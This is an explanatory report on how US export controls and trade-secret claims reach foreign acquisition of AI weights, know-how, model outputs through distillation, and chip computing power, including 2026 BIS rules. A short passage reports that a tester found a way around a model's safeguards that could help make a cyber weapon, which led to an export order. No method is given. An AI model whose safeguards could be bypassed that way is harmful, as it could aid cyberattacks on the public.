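# Export controls and private rights against foreign acquisition of AI capabilities: how far each reaches

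## Which laws apply when an AI capability leaves the country?

Governments can use export controls, and companies can use private rights, to try to stop a foreign rival from acquiring an artificial intelligence (AI) capability. Export controls forbid people to send or release listed items to certain places, people or uses without a government licence. Private rights are legal claims that the owner of a model or a secret can bring in its own name, for example for theft of a trade secret or breach of contract. Because export controls protect national security and private rights protect the owner's investment, a single event can violate both, only one, or neither.

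Most of the argument about these laws concerns the United States and China. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, Chinese developers have tried to get around US restrictions on advanced chips by finding computing power elsewhere, by industrial espionage, and by training their models on the answers of American models. China is the main example of an adversary state, a country that US law singles out for restriction on security grounds. Russia is another, and the list differs from rule to rule.

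### What the recipient gets

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they encode its core capabilities, according to a 2024 report by RAND, a US research organisation. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) explains that the weights and the architecture (the plan for how the numbers combine) together make up the whole working model. The weights are a file, so anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, or adapt it to new purposes, without repeating the research behind it.

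Know-how is harder to isolate. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. These exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads at once, and some are very small. Experts at the project's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which today's language models depend, could leak through an overheard phone call. Know-how is also valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. A thief who gets only know-how has no working model, but with the necessary chips, data and engineers can apply it to every model built afterwards.

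Outputs are the answers a model gives. A customer who uses a model over the internet sees only its outputs, not its weights, architecture or source code. A single output is worth very little to a rival developer, but millions of them are worth a good deal because of a technique called distillation.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Engineers put questions to a strong "teacher" model and ask it to explain its answers. They then use the questions, answers and explanations to adjust the weights of a weaker "student" model until its answers come closer to the teacher's. The student receives none of the teacher's weights. Its own weights are different but reproduce some of the same skills, and the engineers can choose which skills by choosing what to ask. They can also use the teacher less directly, to clean the student's training data or grade its attempts at hard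 problems.

Distillation is not improper in itself. CNAS cites Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions for release, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models. The dispute is over who gets access to the teacher model, on what terms, and for what purpose.

Unlike weights, know-how and outputs, computing power contains nothing a model developer made, but the recipient needs it to use them. Running stolen weights requires chips, and applying a stolen training method requires far more of them.

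### Five routes

Suppose a Californian company called Larkfield has built one of the world's best models. It keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet. A competitor in an adversary state wants to catch up.

Route 1 is the departing employee. A Larkfield engineer copies the weights and a folder of training notes to a personal drive, resigns, and starts work for the competitor a month later. The copied files are specific items that Larkfield can describe to a court, and its logs may show the copying. But the engineer also remembers how Larkfield trains its models, and inspecting the drive will not show what part of that knowledge the new employer is using.

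Route 2 is remote theft. A foreign intelligence service breaks into Larkfield's network from abroad, copies the same weights file the engineer took and passes it to the competitor. But the service never signed an employment contract or accepted any terms of use, and its agents may never have set foot in the United States. Because it is an arm of a foreign government, it may also be immune from suit.

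In Route 3, the competitor has intermediaries in other countries open proxy accounts that hide who is behind them. It uses these accounts to send Larkfield's model several million programming questions, and trains its own model on the replies. Larkfield's terms of service bar customers from the competitor's country and forbid anyone from using the replies to build a rival model. The competitor receives only outputs, all of which Larkfield's own system sent to paying accounts. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, so this hypothetical is close to a live dispute.

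*Route 4: chips abroad.* The competitor sets up a subsidiary in a third country. The subsidiary buys servers containing US-designed chips, or rents time on someone else's, and the competitor's engineers use them from their home country. The competitor gains computing power without taking any secrets or outputs from Larkfield. If the subsidiary rents the servers, no hardware enters the adversary state.

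*Route 5: the open release.* Larkfield publishes its weights on a public website, and the competitor downloads them. The competitor gets the same file it would have obtained through the engineer or the hackers, but the law treats the release differently because Larkfield chose to give the file away.

### A private right and an export control compared

The most relevant US export rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian items that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. The closest private counterpart is a claim under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), which lets owners of trade secrets sue in federal court for misappropriation, meaning the acquisition of a secret by improper means, or its disclosure or use without consent.

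| | Trade-secret claim (private right) | Export control |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the action | The owner of the secret | The government |
| Whom it binds | People who wrongly acquire, disclose or use the secret | Everyone who deals in the item, including its owner |
| When it acts | Usually after the transfer | Usually before it, through the need for a licence |
| What the claimant or government must prove | That the information was secret and valuable, that the owner protected it, and that the defendant misappropriated it | That the rules covered the item and the defendant broke them; for a crime, that the breach was wilful |
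| What the remedy is | Court orders and money for the owner | Fines, prison, forfeiture and loss of the right to export |

Larkfield can waive a private right, or decline to use it because a lawsuit would be slow, embarrassing or bad for business, but it must comply with an export control. If the rules restrict a technology, Larkfield needs a licence to send its own work to its foreign partner. It may also need one to show that work to a foreign engineer in its California office. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export.

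Contracts bind even fewer people. Larkfield's terms of service bind whoever opened the account. If that was an intermediary, Larkfield has to show that the terms also bind the competitor before it can sue the competitor for breaking them. Lawyers quoted in a Wall Street Journal explainer, which the Hindustan Times carried in September 2026, thought American companies could bring such claims but would struggle to gather conclusive evidence against a firm that had worked through overseas middlemen.

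Export controls generally apply earlier than trade-secret remedies, but there are exceptions. A licence requirement applies before anything ships, and BIS can impose one on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, a notice that specified transactions now need a licence, as Commerce did to the AI developer Anthropic in June 2026. A trade-secret owner mostly acts after the secret has been taken. Still, the DTSA, in the U.S. Code's *Civil proceedings* section, lets a court forbid misappropriation that is only threatened. In extraordinary circumstances, a court may also order the seizure of property without first hearing the other side. Larkfield could try for a seizure order if it learned of the engineer's drive in time and the engineer still had it.

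The same section limits what Larkfield can do about the engineer's memory. A court may not bar someone from taking a job, and any conditions it puts on the new job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows. An owner must sue within three years of when it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence.

The route matters so much because of what each side must prove. The U.S. Code defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because it is not generally known or readily ascertainable by proper means, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and electronic espionage, so the remote theft is easily covered. Distillation is a poor fit because the statute excludes reverse engineering and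 independent derivation from improper means, and a competitor will argue that studying a product's answers is reverse engineering. Larkfield would reply that opening accounts under false names is misrepresentation. After an open release, the owner has no trade-secret claim over the published weights, because it consented to their release and they are no longer secret.

Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for export controls, the government must prove wilfulness to get a criminal conviction, which can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. For a civil penalty it need only prove a violation, although some of the prohibitions themselves require knowledge. One makes it unlawful to buy, store, use or finance an item while knowing that someone has broken, or is about to break, the export rules involving it. A middleman in the chip trade can therefore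 be liable for a shipment that someone else made.

But export controls apply only to items the rules cover. BIS excludes from the EAR most unclassified technology and software that has been made public without restrictions on further distribution, and posting on a public website counts as making it public. If weights are technology or software in this sense, Larkfield's open release escapes both export control and private claims, which makes open release the route the law restricts least, even though it gives away the most.

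A successful DTSA claimant can recover its losses and any further gain the defendant made, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount. Export penalties do not compensate victims, so Larkfield would receive none of the civil fine, which the statute caps at $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The power to bar an offender from exporting may be more useful than a fine, since it can affect a company that depends on American goods or customers sooner.

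### Three kinds of jurisdiction

A law can fit the facts of a case and still have no effect on someone abroad. Lawyers distinguish three powers, which the American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a guide written for judges, calls jurisdiction to prescribe, to adjudicate and to enforce.

Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules for given people or conduct. The EAR apply to US-origin items anywhere in the world, so a trader who resells an American chip from one foreign country to another (a "reexport") is subject to US rules even if nobody in the United States takes part. International law gives countries fairly broad jurisdiction to prescribe. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* explains that there must be a "genuine connection" between the country and what it regulates. Conduct abroad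 can supply that connection if it has substantial effects at home or threatens national security, as espionage does. US domestic law sets tighter limits, because courts presume that a federal statute covers only conduct in the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise.

Jurisdiction to adjudicate is a court's power to hear a case against a particular defendant. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), plaintiffs sued a German carmaker in a US court over wrongs that one of its foreign subsidiaries had allegedly committed entirely overseas. The Supreme Court held that a US court could not hear such claims against a multinational that was not "essentially at home" where the court sat, unless the claims had enough connection to that place. Larkfield's competitor has no American office and perhaps no American customers, so it would make a similar objection. Larkfield might answer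 by pointing to the engineer's conduct in California, but only if it could tie the competitor to that conduct.

Jurisdiction to enforce, the power to make people comply or punish them if they do not, mostly stops at the border. Suppose that Larkfield wins a judgment of $200 million, and that the competitor keeps $5 million in a New York bank and everything else at home. An American court can reach the $5 million. According to the American Society of International Law guide, the United States may not seize the rest abroad, even if its law validly covered the conduct and its court validly heard the case. Larkfield would need a court in the competitor's country to recognise the judgment, meaning to give it legal effect there. American officials likewise may not investigate or make arrests in another country without its consent, but they need no foreign court to stop goods that have not yet left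 the United States.

William Dodge argues in *The Structural Rules of Transnational Law* that these rules work together, so a country's ability to regulate conduct abroad depends on the scope of its statutes, the reach of its courts and the enforcement of their judgments. A large country has an advantage because a foreign defendant is more likely to have contacts with it. The size of that advantage against a defendant that has arranged its affairs to avoid such contacts will vary with the route. For each of the five routes, the question is whether any one law combines a rule that covers the conduct, a court or agency that can decide against the person responsible, and something within reach to enforce the decision against.

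## How do export controls follow goods and technology abroad?

The EAR attach to items rather than to people or places, so they can govern a resale between two foreign companies. An exporter asks first whether the item is subject to the EAR, then whether the EAR regulate what it plans to do with the item, and finally whether that act needs a licence.

### What makes an item subject to the EAR

Every item in the United States is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under section 734.3, including goods in transit between two other countries. US-origin items are subject to the EAR wherever they are.

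The EAR can also cover a foreign-made product because of its US content. BIS ignores controlled US content below a minimum share, called the *de minimis* level, which is usually 25% of the product's value but 10% for a few heavily embargoed destinations. A $1 million German machine containing $200,000 of controlled US parts could therefore fall outside the EAR if shipped to Brazil, but not if shipped to Iran. Some sensitive parts have no minimum, so any amount makes the whole product subject to the EAR.

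These grounds would miss many of the chips that matter most for AI. American companies design them, but factories in Taiwan make them, and a finished chip may go straight to a customer in Asia without entering the United States. BIS reaches such chips through several foreign direct product rules, which make some foreign-made items subject to the EAR because of the American technology behind them. BIS (2022) gathered these rules into one section and explained that they determine whether a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR at all.

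According to BIS guidance, an item can qualify in two ways. It may be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or it may come from a factory abroad that is itself the product of US technology or relies on a major piece of equipment that is. Nearly all advanced chip factories use some American machines, so the factory test can cover a chip that no American designed, made or sold.

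Each rule in the family has its own limits on products and on destinations or recipients. The rule for advanced computing chips once applied only to certain destinations. In January 2025 BIS widened it to match a new worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). BIS has since abandoned that scheme but kept the rule's worldwide scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a covered chip also remains subject to the EAR when it is built into a foreign-made server.

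### The acts that the EAR regulate

An ordinary export or reexport sends an item across a border. An in-country transfer is a change in who uses an item, or what they use it for, within a single foreign country, so a chip can be transferred without being moved.

People can also export technology without shipping anything. Revealing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States is a "deemed export", and a training guide from the industry association SEMI (2026) lists webinars, telephone calls, factory tours and computer access among the ways to make one. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose. The equivalent abroad is a "deemed reexport". If a Dutch company shows controlled US technology to a Chinese engineer in Eindhoven, that counts in law as sending the technology to China. Both concepts cover technology and source code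 but not hardware, so a Chinese engineer in California can use a controlled chip without a licence, provided nobody reveals the controlled technology behind it.

The definition of a release has narrowed in a way that affects departing employees. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a person released technology by applying abroad personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States. The current definition, which dates from 2016, omits that wording and covers inspection and oral or written exchange. Larkfield's former engineer may still be exporting controlled technology if he explains it to new colleagues, but silently using what he remembers is much harder to fit into the definition.

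For years, this list did not include renting out a computer. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. Under that advice, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could apparently rent the same chip in Malaysia.

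### When an act needs a licence

An item subject to the EAR does not necessarily need a licence. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Rules on Foreign-Made Goods to Be Amended* explains, the exporter must check the item's classification, destination, end user and end use. The exporter needs a licence if a requirement applies on any of these grounds.

Classification means finding the item's code on BIS's control list. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. An important measure for these chips is total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in the values it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

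The destination matters because BIS sorts countries into groups. The most relevant here is Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) shows that the group also includes much smaller economies, such as Eritrea, Haiti and Nicaragua. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules name it separately.

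An end-use control depends on what the recipient will do with the item. BIS has warned, for example, that a supplier may need a licence to send advanced chips to any data-centre company if it knows that the company will use them to train AI models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability of such use.

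If a licence is required, BIS applies a review policy to the application. An applicant has a real chance of approval under case-by-case review but should expect a refusal under a presumption of denial.

### Controls that depend on who the recipient is

The Entity List names foreign parties that the US government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. A committee of several departments can add a party without a court ruling when specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the party has acted against those interests. For most listed parties, the licence requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, so a supplier may need permission to send them even an ordinary laptop.

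An ordinary listing, however, does not bring new items under the EAR, so a foreign-made product that was outside the regulations stays outside them when it goes to a listed company. BIS dealt with this for some companies by adding a footnote to their entries. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the October 2022 BIS rule that began the present chip controls, gave 28 Chinese entities the "footnote 4" designation, which triggers a wider version of the foreign direct product rule.

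BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table* shows that the wider footnote 4 rule can cover any kind of foreign-made item that derives from certain US electronics, computing or telecommunications technology, or from a factory built on that technology. The seller must also know that a footnote 4 company is a party to the deal, or that the item will go into, or help to make, equipment that such a company produces, buys or orders. Suppose a Taiwanese factory with American machines makes a cheap processor, far too weak to count as an advanced chip. The EAR may not apply if the factory sells it to most Chinese buyers, but the factory needs a licence to sell the same processor to a server manufacturer if it knows that a footnote 4 company has ordered the servers.

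A company on a list can get around it by trading through an affiliate with a different name. BIS extended its lists to affiliates in 2025, then suspended the extension for a year that November. For advanced chips, BIS has a broader rule that doesn't depend on a list. Since 17 November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send these chips to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the company operates. The rule covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt as well as its office in Beijing.

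The status of this headquarters rule became unclear by accident. The AI Diffusion Rule moved part of it into a different section in January 2025, and four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements. Exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, stated that it had not. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) treats this as a clarification rather than a new control. The guidance also allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using chips they already had "until further notice."

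### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It kept the licence requirement for China but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both limits.

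The applicant must meet many conditions. It must show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders or divert factory capacity from them. The total processing performance of the chips it exports to China and Macau may not exceed half that of the same product it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. If American customers have received 100,000 of a chip, up to 50,000 can go to China and Macau. An independent laboratory must also test samples from every shipment, and the testing must take place in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States on their way to China.

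Other conditions cover remote use of the chips. The applicant must give BIS a list of intended remote users that are located, or have their ultimate parent, in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. It must obtain the buyer's procedures for checking customers and confirm that no military, military-intelligence or Entity List user will get remote access. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must also verify that the buyer will not pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. BIS has little means of checking these promises about conduct inside China, but a false certification exposes the exporter to liability.

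The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. Reexports from third countries still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. So a Chinese cloud company can apply for H200s for a data centre in Shanghai with some hope of success, while its Malaysian subsidiary should expect a refusal for the same chips.

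### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) went on public display on 16 November 2026 (RIN 0694-AK50) and took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it is binding while the agency collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Because of an executive order, the rule uses "super intelligence" or "SI" where older rules use "AI".

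The main addition is an end-use control in a new section, 744.24. A supplier needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre, in any country, that will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. This is close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites from TechCrunch.

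Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that splitting the chips between buildings does not avoid the controls if networks join the buildings into a single pool. The supplier also needs a licence if it had reason to know that an intermediary, such as a Singaporean firm, would rent the chips and train a model on them for a Chinese company. The supplier must ask the data centre how it checks its customers and who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to answer, a supplier that ships anyway risks breaking the rule, though law firms differ slightly on why. Katten and Holland & Knight read the rule as presuming that the supplier then knows of the forbidden use, while the National Law Review article treats the refusal as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping.

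The control also applies after delivery. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold a year after buying its chips, the owner, operator or other party making the change needs a licence, because the new use counts as an in-country transfer even though the chips have not moved. Suppliers who ship without a licence must warn the recipient about this requirement, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). Systems that only recommend products or content to users are exempt, unless they incorporate generative models.

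BIS made three other changes. Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. No licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities, but BIS's summary names only the five countries. Chip factories and packaging companies now have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls. BIS also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including a control on model weights that it had never enforced.

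BIS's power to do all this is open to argument. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new authority from Congress to regulate remote access. BIS can reply that it is regulating chips according to their end use, and that the existing statute plainly covers chips. That reply is strong for a new shipment and fairly strong for a change of use. It is weakest for a data centre that was already serving Chinese customers and continues to do so, since neither the chips nor their use has changed. BIS gave those operators 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". In that passage, it threatens to restrict their supply of chips, not to fine them.

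BIS also now maintains that the headquarters rule, which covers chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, always included chips in a third country if a Chinese company was the indirect purchaser or remotely used more than half of the data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule on this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable, and the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the idea that renting to China had been illegal since 2023 without anyone noticing. The criticism seems fair, because BIS had told companies for years that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR. A company that relied on this would have a good defence to any charge of wilfulness. BIS's reading also affects future deployments, because the "more than half" test, as Holland & Knight quote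 it, has no minimum size. A data centre of 300 chips that serves mainly one Chinese customer is far below the November threshold but could still need a licence.

In early December 2026 the main licence requirements for advanced chips were these:

| Transaction | Since | BIS's review policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to end users in China or Macau | October 2022, with later changes | Case by case for exports from the US of chips up to about the H200's level, on conditions; otherwise presumption of denial |
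| Sales outside those places to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country | November 2023 | Presumption of denial |
| Supply to a data centre anywhere that gives such companies more than 12 million TPP | November 2026 | Case by case |
| Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | November 2026 | Case by case; exemption for US-headquartered recipients |

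### A Taiwanese chip in a Malaysian data centre

Suppose Larkfield's competitor, headquartered in China, owns a data centre in Malaysia through a local subsidiary. In December 2026 the subsidiary orders 2,000 H100-class chips for $60 million. An American company designed the chip, a factory in Taiwan makes it, and a Taiwanese firm builds it into servers and ships them to Malaysia.

The foreign direct product rule makes the chip subject to the EAR even though it never enters the United States, because it meets the performance test for an advanced chip and comes from a factory that uses American machines. The chip stays subject to the EAR inside the Taiwanese server.

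The factory is responsible for its own deliveries. If the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized" under BIS's rules, the factory may need a licence to deliver the chips, even to a customer next door, and is liable if it delivers them without a required licence. This problem does not arise with an approved American designer, but the factory would still be at risk if it knew that the chips were going on to the competitor.

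Shipping the servers from Taiwan to Malaysia is a reexport, and it requires a licence on three grounds. First, Malaysia is one of the five new destinations, and the exemption for American recipients does not apply. Second, the buyer's ultimate parent is Chinese. Third, if the parent's engineers will use all 2,000 chips, the data centre will be giving a Chinese company about 32 million TPP, well over the threshold. The January policy does not apply because it covers shipments from the United States to China. The server maker should expect a refusal because the buyer's parent is Chinese.

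If the server maker ships anyway, it is the party most directly liable. The licence requirement for shipments to Malaysia applies regardless of what the maker knew about the buyer, so an honest mistake about ownership would not rule out a civil penalty. That penalty could reach $120 million, because the statute caps it at twice the value of the transaction. If the maker acted wilfully, it would face the criminal penalties too. The American designer is liable if it made the sale itself, or if it helped to arrange the deal knowing there was no licence.

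The Malaysian subsidiary breaks the law if it buys or uses the servers knowing that someone has violated the EAR in supplying them. Its bank could be liable if it finances the purchase with the same knowledge. Its parent, the competitor in China, may also be liable, because the law covers those who cause, order or assist a violation. They face the same legal penalties as the server maker, but the United States can more easily put them on the Entity List, or ban them from receiving American items, than collect a fine in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing.

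*Later use.* In a variation on this example, an independent Malaysian company owns the data centre and bought its chips lawfully in 2025 for local customers. In 2027 it rents all 2,000 to the competitor. The Malaysian company needs a licence because it has changed the end use, even though no chip crosses a border and no secret is passed on. This time it is the liable party, and the original seller is liable only if it knew at the time of sale what the chips would be used for.

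The date of the original sale would also have mattered. In the summer of 2023 the competitor's subsidiary could probably have bought the chips without a licence, provided that neither company was on the Entity List and no forbidden end use was involved. From 17 November that year it would have needed a licence because its parent was Chinese.

### No item, no violation

All of these rules require both a regulated item and a regulated act. If the competitor's own researchers, working from published papers, invent a better training method and test it on chips made without American technology, they have received nothing subject to the EAR, and BIS has nothing to license. Export controls do not give Larkfield or the United States a monopoly on the method, even if it is identical to Larkfield's.

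This independence is difficult to achieve for chips, because the foreign direct product rule can cover anything made in a factory that uses certain American equipment. It is easier for ideas and software, because researchers in different countries can arrive at the same idea without any shipment between them, and the regulations have no equivalent of the factory test for ideas.

As an exception to the need for a regulated item, the EAR restrict some activities of "US persons", including American citizens and permanent residents abroad, even where every item involved is foreign. The October 2022 rule used this power to stop US persons from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. An American engineer who helps a Chinese factory make advanced chips can therefore break the rules even if all the equipment is Chinese, although a Chinese colleague doing the same work would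 not.

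## Do export controls cover model weights and remote use of a model?

A set of weights is a file, so a government can control its export much as it controls the export of a blueprint. Remote use fits the export rules less easily, because the customer abroad sends a question and receives an answer while the model stays on its owner's servers. The US government tried to control both: it added the weights of the most powerful models to its export control list in January 2025 and restricted access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. By the end of November 2026, it had withdrawn both measures.

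### The 2025 control on weights

BIS created the first control on weights in the AI Diffusion Rule, its short-lived worldwide licensing scheme. The rule added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of "closed" models (those with unpublished weights) trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that BIS used training computation as a stand-in for a model's performance. Running at full 8-bit speed, 20,000 H100 chips would need about a month to perform 10^26 operations.

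The rule required a licence to send such weights to any country, because a copied file can go anywhere in the world instantly. But companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 allied jurisdictions could send weights without a licence to any facility that met BIS's security standards, unless it was in Macau or a D:5 country. Larkfield could have run its model from a secure data centre in India, but an application to send the weights to China would have faced a presumption of denial.

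BIS excluded published weights from 4E091, along with the weights of any closed model less powerful than the best published one. Each release of a better open model would therefore have removed some closed models from the control.

The Diffusion Rule also had a foreign direct product rule for weights. It made a closed model subject to the EAR if the developer trained it, anywhere in the world, on chips subject to US controls. Most advanced chips are subject to those controls, so a company that trained a very large closed model in Israel would apparently have needed an American licence to send the weights to a customer in Poland. Gibson Dunn called the scope "breathtaking" and doubted that foreign developers would learn of the US claim to jurisdiction, or submit to it if they did.

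### What controls weights now

Exporters were due to start complying with the control on weights on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce published a press release about abandoning the Diffusion Rule. Some lawyers have since written that BIS rescinded the rule, and others that BIS only stopped enforcing it. Commerce wrote in one version of the release that it had "announced" a rescission and in the other that it had "initiated" one.

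The second description was correct. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by the audit office of the US Congress, found in May 2026 that the rule would remain legally in effect until Commerce finished repealing it. Commerce had told GAO it had not taken the necessary steps. GAO also concluded that the policy of not enforcing the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

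4E091 stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months. BIS removed it on 19 November 2026 through its rule on remote access to chips, and Holland & Knight note that BIS also removed the foreign direct product rule for weights.

No entry on the control list now names model weights. Weights that are in the United States or come from there can still be subject to the EAR as unlisted technology or software, so the controls on particular recipients and uses apply. Larkfield would need a licence to send its weights to a company on the Entity List, or to anyone it knew would use them for Chinese military intelligence. BIS could also impose a licence requirement by sending Larkfield an "is informed" letter. Otherwise, Larkfield could probably send the weights to an unlisted Chinese company for ordinary commercial use without a licence, although an American supplier would need one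 to sell that company even a single H100.

This gap also means that an engineer who leaves with a copy of the weights and takes it to China may be stealing a trade secret without violating export controls, if the new employer is not on a restricted-party list and plans no prohibited use.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the two were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was open to the public with safeguards, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and far fewer users.

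The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Foreign persons included companies incorporated abroad but not lawful permanent residents. The order could also affect Anthropic's business customers. If an American company had built Fable 5 into its internal software, a foreign employee in its Chicago office might be using a controlled model without knowing it.

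Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The two sides disagreed about what had prompted the order. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow bypass, which exposed a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had first tried and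 failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded of the two products, remained unavailable to everyone because the letter gave no exemption for it.

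The government lifted the order on 30 June, according to *The Wrong Lever*, by the newsletter writer adakonig. The think tank CEPA also describes the ban as lifted, although S&P Global (2026) wrote in mid-July of a partial reversal. The government did not concede the legal point. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had needed no review by other departments, unlike a decision on a licence application. He added that AI companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models."

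### Is a model "technology"?

The order was lawful only if the model was something Commerce can control, a foreigner's use of it counted as an export, reexport or transfer, and the provisions Commerce cited allowed a requirement covering every foreigner in the world.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR, defines technology as information that someone needs in order to develop, make or use goods, software or another technology. The statute's word for this need is "necessary", while the EAR's is "required". Weights fit this definition fairly well, since nobody can run Fable 5 without them. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export control. BIS also seems to have viewed weights as technology in 2025, since the "E" in 4E091 is the control list's letter for technology.

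The June letter, however, named the models, not their weights. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, and that the letter did not identify any item whose development, production or use required the models. The EAR's definition of technology mentions "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and was almost certainly not written with language models in mind.

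These are mostly drafting problems and probably not fatal. Commerce could reply that a model is its weights and architecture, and a court might well accept that. Whether weights count as technology or software still matters for Anthropic's staff. If weights are technology, giving them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco is probably a deemed export. If they are software, they look more like object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and the EAR do not treat the release of object code inside the United States as an export.

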